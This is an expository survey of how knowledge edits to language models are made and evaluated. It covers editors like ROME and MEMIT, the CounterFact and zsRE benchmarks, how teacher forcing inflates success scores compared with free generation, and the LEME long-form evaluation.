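# Testing knowledge-edited language models on long outputs and free-text edits

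## What is a knowledge edit, and how is its success usually measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. After the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next, and most of that probability goes to "Paris". This fact is implicit in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some of what a model learns is wrong, and some goes out of date, such as the name of a prime minister. Retraining the model to correct one fact costs far too much. Knowledge editing makes a targeted change to what a trained language model states as fact, without retraining it. Researchers call a method that makes such changes an editor.

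A common test edit changes the location a model gives for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, an example used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The new fact is deliberately false. If it were true, the model might already have partly learned it, and a correct answer after the edit would be weak evidence that the edit worked. Earlier benchmarks often tested only changes to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it is.

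Most editing methods take the change as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The edit replaces the object $o$ with a new object $o'$, here Rome, which Ma, Ju and colleagues write as $(s, r, o \to o')$ in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, $p(s, r)$, and the model's continuation shows which object it currently associates with them. Triples have a direction, and Meng and colleagues warn that a model stores the two directions separately. Changing both "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The famous iron tower in Rome is the Eiffel Tower" therefore takes two edits, even though a human reader would see them as one fact.

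### How editors make the change

The simplest editing method is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the one new sentence until $-\log P[o' \mid p(s,r)]$ is small. Training on a single example tends to overfit, so constrained fine-tuning keeps every weight within a small $\epsilon$ of its old value, or $\|\theta' - \theta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. A variant replaces this limit with weight decay, which penalizes large changes.

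Locate-then-edit methods start from a hypothesis about where in the network a fact sits. In ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editor of Meng and colleagues, the place is one weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block, a part of each layer that processes one token position at a time. The method treats $W$ as a lookup table in which a key vector $k_*$, read off at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", retrieves a value vector $v_*$. Gradient descent finds a $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", and a closed formula then writes the new pair into the matrix while disturbing the stored keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible:

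$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \ \text{ such that } \ \hat{W}k_* = v_*, \qquad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top .$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the error the old matrix makes on the new pair. The key depends only on the subject, and the value encodes both the relation and the new object. The search for $v_*$ also penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

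*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to thousands of triples at once with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together, rather than requiring $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as relaxing an equality constraint to least squares. MEMIT also spreads the change roughly equally over several neighbouring layers.

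Another family of methods trains a network to do the editing. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, in which small auxiliary networks transform the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a more targeted weight change. For a single token position, this gradient is the product of two vectors, so the networks can work on the vectors instead of a full matrix. Their training rewards the new answer on a rewording of the question and penalises any change in the model's output on an unrelated question.

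*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which stores each edit as text outside the model. A trained classifier estimates the probability that a question falls under one of these edits. If the probability is at least 0.5, a small "counterfactual model" answers from the question and the stored edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

In-context editing goes further by supplying the new fact in the prompt, much like an instruction, and changing no weights. IKE is the standard example, and *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) compares it directly with editors that rewrite weights. For SERAC and IKE, "the edited model" therefore means the original model plus what the method adds to it.

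### What a test record contains

Most of the edits come from two datasets. One is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), which began as a question-answering dataset. Each record contains a question, a rewording of it, the answer that the edit should install, and an unrelated question with its own answer. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the question is about the year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned, the answer is 1958, and the unrelated question is about the date the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The target answers in their version are true. Ma and colleagues follow a later practice and use an alternative answer as the target, so zsRE scores from different papers are not always for the same task.

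CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains 21,919 records. Each record gives the subject, the relation, the old object, the new object (always false) and the prompt used to make the edit. It also includes two paraphrases, ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the old object, ten prompts meant to start a longer text, and reference articles from Wikipedia. For the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which the edited model should still place in Paris. The prompts for longer text test the fact indirectly. For example, a sensible continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" depends on which city the tower is in, although the prompt doesn't name one.

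### The four short-query measures

An edit should change the model's answers to inputs within its scope, which Mitchell and colleagues define as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. Three of the usual measures use inputs from inside the scope, while locality uses inputs from outside it. Some papers use other names for these measures, such as reliability for efficacy and specificity for locality. Unless stated otherwise, the formulas below follow the CounterFact definitions in the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, with $P$ denoting the edited model's probabilities and an average taken over all $N$ edits.

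*Efficacy* asks whether the edit took. The prompt is exactly the one that the editor worked from, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and the edit passes if "Rome" is now more probable than "Paris":

$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,P(o'_i \mid p(s_i, r_i)) > P(o_i \mid p(s_i, r_i))\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The condition on zsRE is stricter, requiring $o'_i$ to be the most probable continuation. Suppose an edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 3 per cent, "Paris" 2 per cent and "London" 40 per cent. The edit succeeds under the CounterFact rule because "Rome" is more probable than "Paris", even though the model would answer "London". When an answer has several tokens, scorers often supply the correct earlier tokens while checking each later one, a practice known as teacher forcing.

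*Generalisation* repeats the comparison on rewordings of the prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower can be found in the city of":

$$\text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{q \in R_i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,P(o'_i \mid q) > P(o_i \mid q)\,\big],$$

where $R_i$ is the set of paraphrases for edit $i$. Some CounterFact paraphrases begin with a stray sentence on another topic, which tests whether the edit tolerates a little preceding text. That is about as demanding as the rewording gets. Ma and colleagues object that existing benchmarks mostly make minor changes of wording, a long way from the roundabout manner in which people ask about things in conversation.

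*Locality* turns the comparison round and applies it to the neighbours. After "The Louvre is located in the city of", the edited model should still prefer Paris:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{q \in B_i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,P(o_i \mid q) > P(o'_i \mid q)\,\big],$$

with $B_i$ the neighbourhood prompts. Other papers score it differently. zsRE uses accuracy on the unrelated question. Mitchell and colleagues, for MEND, measure how far the whole distribution over answers has moved on a randomly chosen input $x$, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$, which is zero if nothing changed. Random inputs make for an easy test, since an edit to the Eiffel Tower is far more likely to spill over onto the Louvre than onto a question about a football team, and this is why CounterFact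 has neighbours at all. But the neighbours are always other subjects. None of these rules checks whether the edited model still has the right architect for the Eiffel Tower, or the right year of completion.

Meng and colleagues combine efficacy, generalisation and locality into one score using the harmonic mean, $3/(1/E + 1/G + 1/L)$. This score is low if any of the three is low, so an editor cannot score well by making the model output "Rome" for every prompt.

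*Portability* concerns facts that follow from the edit. A tower in Rome is a tower in Italy, so the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the country of" should now lead to "Italy", a word that appears nowhere in the edit. The score is plain accuracy:

$$\text{Portability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{(q,a) \in Q_i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{the edited model answers } q \text{ with } a\,\big],$$

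where $Q_i$ pairs each implied question with its new answer. The CounterFact and zsRE records described above have no field for such questions, so researchers draw them from elsewhere. Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *K-Edit*, use 3,000 "multi-hop" questions, which chain two to four facts together. Their illustration is a change of British prime minister, after which the prime minister's wife should change as well. Mitchell and colleagues include true-or-false questions among their harder cases; the equivalent here is "True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

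Portability is the least settled of the four measures because someone has to decide what follows from a false premise. The Eiffel Tower stands beside the Champ de Mars, a park in Paris. If an edit places the tower in Rome, either the park has moved too or the tower no longer stands beside it. Both are logically consistent with the edit, so a question about the park could belong to the portability test or the locality test. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous.

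### Two early measures of longer text

ROME and MEMIT also came with two automatic scores for text that the edited model writes by itself. One, for fluency, is an entropy over *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. With $f_n(k)$ for the share of all *n*-grams in the text that are the particular *n*-gram $k$, the score is a weighted combination, over pairs ($n=2$) and triples of words ($n=3$), of

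$$H_n = -\sum_k f_n(k)\,\log_2 f_n(k).$$

If a damaged model writes "Rome Rome Rome Rome", the text contains only one distinct pair and one distinct triple of words, so its entropy is zero. Varied prose scores high. Edited models often fail by repeating themselves, so the check is useful, but it depends only on how often word pairs and triples occur. Replacing every "Rome" with "Oslo" in a fluent paragraph leaves the entropy unchanged, provided that "Oslo" did not already appear in it. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a text is true, agrees with the edit, or contradicts itself.

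The other score, for consistency with the new fact, compares the generated text with a reference text. Each text becomes a TF-IDF vector, a list with one number per word, which is large if the word is frequent in that text and rare in general. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the texts use words in identical proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. In the ROME paper, the references are articles about other things that have the new property, so for an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they would be articles about other sights in Rome. The MEMIT paper describes the reference as an article about the subject in its main text, but as an article about the object in its appendix. The choice matters a good deal because an article about the Eiffel Tower contains many words associated with Paris, so using it as the reference would favor a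 model that had ignored the edit.

With the right reference, TF-IDF similarity can detect a general shift in vocabulary, such as more piazzas and fewer boulevards, but not what the sentences assert. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, not in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, not in Rome" get the same score because they contain the same words the same number of times. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to rank generated passages for fluency and for agreement with the inserted fact, over 50 edits. But Rosati and colleagues object that the two formulas themselves had not been validated against human judgement, and that they are too coarse to separate efficacy, generalisation, locality and portability in a longer text.

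So evaluation relies mostly on the four short-query measures, which check only the next few tokens. A model could answer "Rome", describe the tower's view over the Seine two sentences later, and still pass the efficacy test. People mostly use these models for paragraphs and conversations, where later sentences matter as much as the first word.

The other limit is the form of the edit. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts, but each must be a separate triple, and Meng and colleagues list spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematical knowledge and procedural knowledge among the things triples do not cover. New information also rarely arrives as a triple. A newspaper report that the Eiffel Tower had moved would give the date, the reason, the engineers and the new address in a few connected sentences, and somebody would have to split it into triples before ROME or MEMIT could use it. In a free-text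 edit, the editing method uses the passage as written.

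## What changes when the edited model has to write its own answer?

In ordinary use, a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Many papers on knowledge editing use an easier test. At each step, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer instead of its own, so a mistake at one token can't affect the ones after it.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_L)$ the target answer of $L$ tokens, and $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, write the model's prediction at position $j$ under teacher forcing as

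$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P(v \mid x,\, y^*_{<j}),$$

and under free generation as

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P(v \mid x,\, \hat{y}_{<j}).$$

The formulas differ only in the prefix. Teacher forcing conditions each prediction on the correct earlier tokens $y^*_{<j}$, while free generation conditions it on the tokens the model has already written, $\hat{y}_{<j}$. Both take the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). The teacher-forced score is usually the share of the $L$ positions where $\hat{y}_j = y^*_j$.

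Teacher forcing can give a failed edit a high score when the answer is several words long, such as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", an example from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Suppose an edit is meant to make this someone's employer, but it fails and the model begins its answer with "Harvard". A teacher-forcing scorer marks that word wrong, supplies "Massachusetts" and checks the next prediction. Almost any model will now predict "Institute of Technology", whoever the question is about, so the failed edit scores 75 per cent if each word counts as one token. In free generation, the model would continue from "Harvard", probably with "University", and score zero.

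Averaging over tokens also hides how rarely the whole answer is right. If each token of a five-token answer is right with probability 0.9 given a correct prefix, token accuracy is 90 per cent, but the model writes the full answer correctly only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, so that getting one token right doesn't affect the chance of getting the next one right, but real errors may not be. At 90 per cent accuracy there is on average half an error per five-token answer, so the share of fully correct answers can range from 50 per cent, if every error falls in a different answer, to 90 per cent, if the errors all fall in a tenth of the answers. Names like the one above are closer to the 50 per cent case, since most of the difficulty is in the first word. The share also falls with length, which matters for free-text edits. If errors are independent,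 a 100-token passage at 99 per cent token accuracy is fully correct only 37 per cent of the time.

With greedy decoding, a model that gets every token right under teacher forcing also writes the full answer unaided, because its own earlier tokens are the correct ones at each step. The reverse is also true. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores by giving partial credit to answers that contain errors, and by ending the test at the last token of the target.

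Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the partial credit on zsRE in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, a paper mainly about models that write the new answer but don't choose it in a multiple-choice question. Before editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7 per cent with teacher forcing and 18.1 per cent when it had to write the exact answer. After editing with AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method that confines its weight changes to directions meant to leave other facts alone, the scores were 96.2 and 78.0 per cent. Some of each gap arises because exact matching can mark synonyms wrong. When a second language model graded the unedited model's free answers for meaning, it accepted 34.0 per cent.

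### The Mirage study

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of the usual editing test produce the high scores. They built a dataset, QAEdit, of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering sets, Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For the question of whom Grete Stern married, for example, the edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola". Unlike CounterFact's false targets, these answers are meant to correct the model, so Yang and colleagues edited only the questions that each model had answered wrongly, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. GPT-4 paraphrased each question and identified its subject, which methods such as ROME need. They also used 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact.

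The three models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. Four of the six editors were MEND, MEMIT, a repaired version of ROME, and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that computes its loss on the answer alone. The other two, GRACE and WISE, leave the original weights in place. GRACE stores edits in a codebook attached to the network's internal representations, while WISE keeps them in a side memory and uses a router to decide which memory handles a query. Every edit began from a fresh copy of the model. (MEND doesn't fit Llama-3's architecture, so that pairing is missing.)

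Yang and colleagues describe a test as having four parts:

| Part | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question | The question after a short instruction to answer it |
| Generation strategy | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Output truncation | Cut at the length of the target | Stop at a full stop, line break or end-of-text marker |
| Metric | Share of tokens that match | GPT-4o-mini marks the answer correct or incorrect |

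Changing all four lowered average efficacy on QAEdit from 95.6 to 38.9 per cent. Efficacy also fell sharply on the older datasets, from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 on CounterFact, so harder questions can't be the main cause. The size of the drop varied widely between editing methods. With Llama-3-8b on QAEdit, ROME fell from 98.7 to 69.1 per cent, while GRACE, which had scored slightly higher than ROME on the usual test, fell from 99.9 to 1.8.

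To find where the points went, they ran five of the editors on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b and varied one part at a time. Put in sequence, with each row making one more part realistic, their results for efficacy in per cent are:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| + instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
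| + free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| + judging model as metric | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| + natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

ROME's score drops by 5.5 points when the instruction is added, 7.9 when the model generates freely, 6.8 when a judge scores the answer, and 22.7 when generation stops naturally. GRACE loses most of its score when the instruction is added, even though the instruction is a single line that usually helps an unedited Llama-3-8b. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's loss to weak generalisation, meaning that the edit hardly works outside the prompt used to make it.

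The size of each loss depends on the other settings. Without the instruction, moving from teacher forcing to free generation lowers ROME's score by only 1.8 points and leaves FT-M's unchanged. Natural stopping then lowers ROME from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent and FT-M from 100 to 20.2. So on the exact prompt used for the edit, these two editors rarely make errors within the answer, and the errors come mainly in the text after it. Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing and truncation together as the main sources of inflation. This is reasonable because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the output, but for most of these editors the stopping point accounts for more of the inflation.

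The end points in the table are less reliable than the general pattern. ROME finishes at 55.6 per cent here and at 69.1 per cent in the full run on the same model and dataset. The difference is far too large to come from randomly sampling 3,000 questions.

### What the model writes after a correct answer

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of continuation in the text beyond the target's length. Some models repeated themselves. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Others continued with irrelevant material. One correctly answered a question about the Indian parliament with the boxer Mary Kom, then went on to her Olympic qualification. Others added false statements, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" in response to a question about April Fools' Day.

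A likely reason is that the editing objective covers only the target tokens. Fine-tuning on "Rome" raises the probability of "Rome" after the prompt, but the loss doesn't include the token after "Rome", so it doesn't teach the model to end its answer there. An unedited model has learned from ordinary text how such answers end, and changing its weights may disrupt this.

Whether a repeated correct answer counts as a failed edit is debatable. The judging model's instructions define a correct answer as one that contains the target's important information and nothing that contradicts it. "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" written three times seems to qualify, but the false sentence about April Fools' Day clearly doesn't. So part of the loss from natural stopping may depend on how strictly GPT-4o-mini judged clumsy but accurate text, although Yang and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed with human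 judgement better than exact matching did.

They then made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model. Average efficacy on QAEdit across all editors and models was about 9 per cent in the realistic test, and FT-M, at 40.5 per cent, was the only editor above 20 per cent on any model. The scoring method explains less of the difference here. ROME scored at most 11.4 per cent even with teacher forcing, because later edits had wrecked the earlier ones. WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat was an exception, scoring 80.2 per cent in the usual test and 19.5 per cent in the realistic one.

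Yang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not test in-context editing, which they concede might do better on question answering.

### Editor rankings under different scoring rules

When a model generates text freely, evaluators still have to decide whether the text is right. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared three scoring rules on the same edits. Their "argmax" rule is teacher-forced token accuracy. "Multiple choice" is CounterFact's comparison of the new answer with the old one. Under "generate", the model writes a fixed number of tokens and the scorer searches them for the target string.

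They tested MEMIT, an in-context editor, and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights. A fourth editor, the context retriever, stores the edits and puts the four most similar to the question into the prompt. The models were GPT-J and GPT2-XL, with 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and 16 edits at a time. On CounterFact with GPT-J, the accuracies in per cent were:

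| Scoring rule | MEMIT | In-context | Retriever | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 86.6 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Argmax | 31.2 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Generate (20 tokens) | 46.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first under multiple choice, last under argmax and third under generate, and its ranks are the same on GPT2-XL. Meng and colleagues, who developed MEMIT, also chose multiple choice as the rule for CounterFact. This rule may suit MEMIT because it compares only two answers. Most other comparisons had the same order under every rule, but on MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-hop questions, the in-context editor beat the retriever under argmax and lost to it under generate.

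Pohl and colleagues then let the models write 64 tokens and checked 200 of the examples by hand. They chose 150 of these because at least one editor had first produced the target string in the second half of its text. False positives increased past about 30 tokens. In one case the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the target was Rome. The model wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome, so the scorer counted a success. The retriever's apparent gain over the in-context editor at greater lengths probably came from such false positives. False negatives were rare once the model had written at least 10 tokens.

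Long outputs thus raised scores for Pohl and colleagues and lowered them for Yang and colleagues. The scoring rules explain the difference. When a scorer only searches for a string, extra text can never turn a success into a failure, and it offers more chances of a lucky match. A judge who reads the whole output can also find a contradiction in it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) uses a judging model to grade outputs from 0 to 5, and one output gets 0 because the edited model gives the edited fact, then retracts it and answers from its original knowledge. A string search would still have found the edited fact.

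Judging models vary in quality, however. On the outputs that Pohl and colleagues had rated by hand, cut at 24 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human raters 90 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Agreement was 88 to 92 per cent for plain string matching and only 63 to 76 per cent for the smaller Mistral-7B. GPT-J and GPT2-XL are old, small models, so the particular order of editors may not carry over to newer ones, but that doesn't affect the finding that a change of rule can reverse the order.

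### Scoring unrelated facts

Locality is harder to score than efficacy because a successful edit should leave unrelated answers unchanged. On zsRE, researchers usually measure locality by teacher-forced token accuracy against the reference answer to an unrelated question. This works only if the model gave the reference answer before the edit.

Liu and colleagues checked this on 2,000 such questions with an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only about 33 per cent of its answers agreed with the reference, according to a judging model. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6 per cent on those questions and 37.6 per cent on the rest. Because the two figures differ by only three points, teacher-forced accuracy is a poor way to detect forgetting.

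They then made 2,000 zsRE edits at once with MEMIT and varied the weight on its penalty for disturbing other facts by a factor of 10,000. The edited model's most probable token after an unrelated question matched the original model's 82.6 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty and 29.4 per cent with the weakest. Teacher-forced accuracy, used as a measure of preserved knowledge, stayed between 39.4 and 43.4 per cent throughout, so every edited model scored higher than the original, which had scored 38.5 per cent.

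Liu and colleagues propose to drop the reference answer and compare the model with its earlier self. If $S_k(\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens immediately after the question, their score is the overlap before and after the edit:

$$\frac{|S_k(\theta) \cap S_k(\theta')|}{k}.$$

A comparison of ten editors found damage that teacher forcing had missed. RLEdit, which trains a network to produce the weight changes, had a teacher-forced locality of 36.7 per cent on zsRE, close to the unedited model's 38.6, but its top token matched the original model's in under 2 per cent of cases. The teacher-forced ranking of the ten editors on zsRE was also almost unrelated to their locality ranking on CounterFact, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.09, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. For the overlap scores, $\tau$ was between 0.75 and 0.97. But CounterFact's locality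 score is a different metric that compares two candidate answers, so the −0.09 can't be attributed to teacher forcing alone.

The overlap score covers only the first token position, so it can miss damage later in the answer. It may also count a change of style as a loss of knowledge. The unedited model matched zsRE's references word for word in 0.2 per cent of cases. After editing with MEMIT at its usual setting, this rose to about 5 per cent, perhaps because the edits had led it to answer with a bare name instead of a sentence. That would change the first token without the model losing any facts.

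### The case for teacher forcing

Teacher forcing takes little compute. The whole target is already available, so one pass through the network gives the predictions at all positions, whereas free generation needs a pass for every new token. Teacher forcing is also stable, because there is no length limit, stopping rule or judging model to choose, and its scores can be compared with years of published results. Gu and colleagues point out faults in the alternatives. Exact matching rejects synonyms, and judging models are expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. They add that most targets have fewer than five tokens while common evaluation templates let outputs run to 512, and they think that having a model grade so much text for so short an answer biases the verdict.

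These are good reasons to use teacher forcing as a quick check during development. As Yang and colleagues stress, however, it is a flawed measure of success because nobody can feed the model the correct tokens outside a test, where the user is asking for them. The saving is also small when a target has five tokens, and comparability is of little use if ROME and GRACE get similar scores when only ROME's edits work in ordinary use.

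An evaluation can remove the partial credit by passing an edit only if the model gets every target token right under teacher forcing. With greedy decoding, this gives the same result as free generation cut at the target's length, but takes only one pass. It still doesn't check what the model writes after the target, where FT-M and ROME lost the most.

### Reporting practice in 2026

Some 2026 papers do report free generation. Jung and colleagues score every editor they test both with teacher forcing and with free generation. After a long run of successive edits from MQuAKE, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 91.2 per cent with teacher forcing and 60.4 per cent with free generation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 98.6 and 20.1 per cent. Jung and colleagues made the edits with fill-in-the-blank prompts but tested free generation in a question-and-answer chat format.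 This change of format seems to have caused part of the drop on Qwen, because AlphaEdit did better there on reworded questions (38.9 per cent) than on the prompts used for the edits.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects teacher forcing as over-optimistic and uses free generation throughout. Gu and colleagues, however, describe teacher forcing as still widely used and cite recent editing methods whose papers rely on it.

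The free-generation tests also differ in how much they let the model write. Jung and colleagues stop the model after 16 tokens and search the text for the target string, so they would miss most of the problems that Yang and colleagues found after the answer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* allows 50 tokens for an ordinary instruction-tuned model and 1,024 for one that reasons before it answers. All of these tests ask a single question and grade the reply, while Rosati and colleagues' long-form test has the edited model write whole passages.

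## Do edits that pass short queries hold up in a paragraph?

The main test of whether edits hold up in longer text is LEME (Long-form Evaluation of Model Editing), which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024. They change one fact, have the edited model write two articles on closely connected subjects, and check both for the new fact, facts that should have stayed the same, and contradictions. LEME uses two articles because an edit can appear in an article about the Eiffel Tower but not in one about the park beside it.

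### Building the paired prompts

The edits come from CounterFact and zsRE. For each edit, Rosati and colleagues search Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, for a partner to the edited subject. They collect every item related to both the subject and the old object, rank the items by how many such relations they have, and keep the top one. In their example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and the partner is the Champ de Mars, which is linked to both the tower and Paris. If an edit to the tower affects text about anything else, it should affect text about such a close neighbour.

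Wikidata also supplies known properties of both entities. The prompts name these properties but leave out their values. One prompt requests an article about the Eiffel Tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The other requests an article about the Champ de Mars that covers its city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The model has to fill in the values from memory, and a grader can compare them with the true values in Wikidata to see which have changed. The full dataset has 3,867 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE.

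The model writes each article without seeing the other. Unless the editor works through the prompt, as IKE does, neither prompt mentions Rome.

### Ratings and labels

LEME covers five qualities with nine statements. Raters score each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Rosati and colleagues designed the first three qualities to extend the short-query measures to longer text:

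| Quality | What raters judge | Short-query counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency | The subject article treats the new fact as true; the related article does not contradict it | Efficacy |
| Factual consistency | Most of the old facts, apart from the edited one, are still true (one statement per article) | Locality |
| Internal consistency | Neither article contradicts itself; the two do not contradict each other | Portability |
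| Topicality | Each article stays on its subject | None |
| Naturalness | Both articles read like human writing | None |

For the human ratings, the researchers took 12 CounterFact edits and prepared three pairs of articles for each. An unedited Llama-2-7B-chat wrote one pair, the same model edited with ROME wrote another, and the researchers wrote the third as if the edit were true. Eight computer science students, in two groups of four, each rated nine pairs, for a total of 648 ratings. Members of a group rated the same pairs, so the survey seems to have covered only 18 of the 36.

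The usual measure of agreement between raters is Krippendorff's $\alpha$,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 if the raters might as well have guessed. For the survey as a whole it was about 0.35. Four of the students had by then replaced earlier raters, whose surveys disagreed badly with the others or gave the middle score throughout, and this had raised $\alpha$ only slightly, from 0.30.

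Agreement between raters varied widely with the quality they were rating. It was 0.55 for edit consistency, 0.21 for factual consistency and naturalness, 0.09 for topicality, 0.01 for contradictions between the articles, and −0.02 for contradictions within an article. Rosati and colleagues conclude that participants generally did not understand the statements about contradiction. The instructions may have confused them. According to the wording of these statements, raters should ignore the old and new facts, but in the worked example of a contradictory pair, one article puts the tower in Rome and the other puts it in Paris, which are the old and new facts. A rater who follows the wording will therefore give the opposite score to one who follows the example.

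In a second procedure, an annotator reads one article and one claim, decides whether the article supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral, and highlights the sentences that justify the decision. The claim may be the new fact, the old fact or some other known fact, such as the year the tower was completed. An article that contradicts even part of a claim counts as contradicting it. Four of the researchers labelled 726 article-claim pairs, and their agreement ($\alpha$) was 0.63 in a pre-test and 0.65 afterwards. It is easier to agree on a narrow question about one claim than on a seven-point rating of a whole article, but these annotators had also designed the scheme, which may have helped them agree. About four-fifths of the labels concern other known facts, so the procedure mostly measures factual consistency.

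Students rated the human-written articles highest. They preferred the unedited model's articles to the ROME-edited model's on almost everything except edit consistency and topicality. The labels are consistent with these ratings, since both the human-written articles and the unedited model's articles supported more of the known facts than the ROME-edited model's did.

### Training the automatic graders

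The human ratings were too few to train a grader, so Rosati and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate more. They collected articles from unedited and edited versions of GPT-J and Llama-2-7B-chat, using 100 held-out prompt pairs, and had GPT-4 rate the articles with the same instructions the students had been given. They used the resulting 7,164 ratings, 796 per statement, to train nine copies of DeBERTaV3, a much smaller language model suited to classification, one for each statement.

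The graders agreed with the students at an $\alpha$ of 0.45 when trained only on GPT-4's ratings. Agreement was 0.62 when the training data also included half of the students' ratings and the graders were tested on the other half. With this added data, the graders gave exactly the student's score 53 per cent of the time and came within one point 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4 reached an $\alpha$ of 0.34, or 0.49 when its prompt included eight rated examples.

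Oddly, the grader agreed with the students better than they agreed with each other. One possible explanation is that it was tested on articles it had already seen. Four students rated each article, so a random split of the ratings would put the same article in both halves. For the main results, the researchers trained the graders on all the human ratings, which left none for a further check.

The graders' agreement with the students was 0.78 for edit consistency, 0.45 for factual consistency and 0.38 for topicality. It was between 0.11 and 0.16 for contradictions within an article, contradictions between articles, and naturalness. The graders are therefore good at detecting the new fact, passable at detecting changes to other facts, and poor at detecting contradictions.

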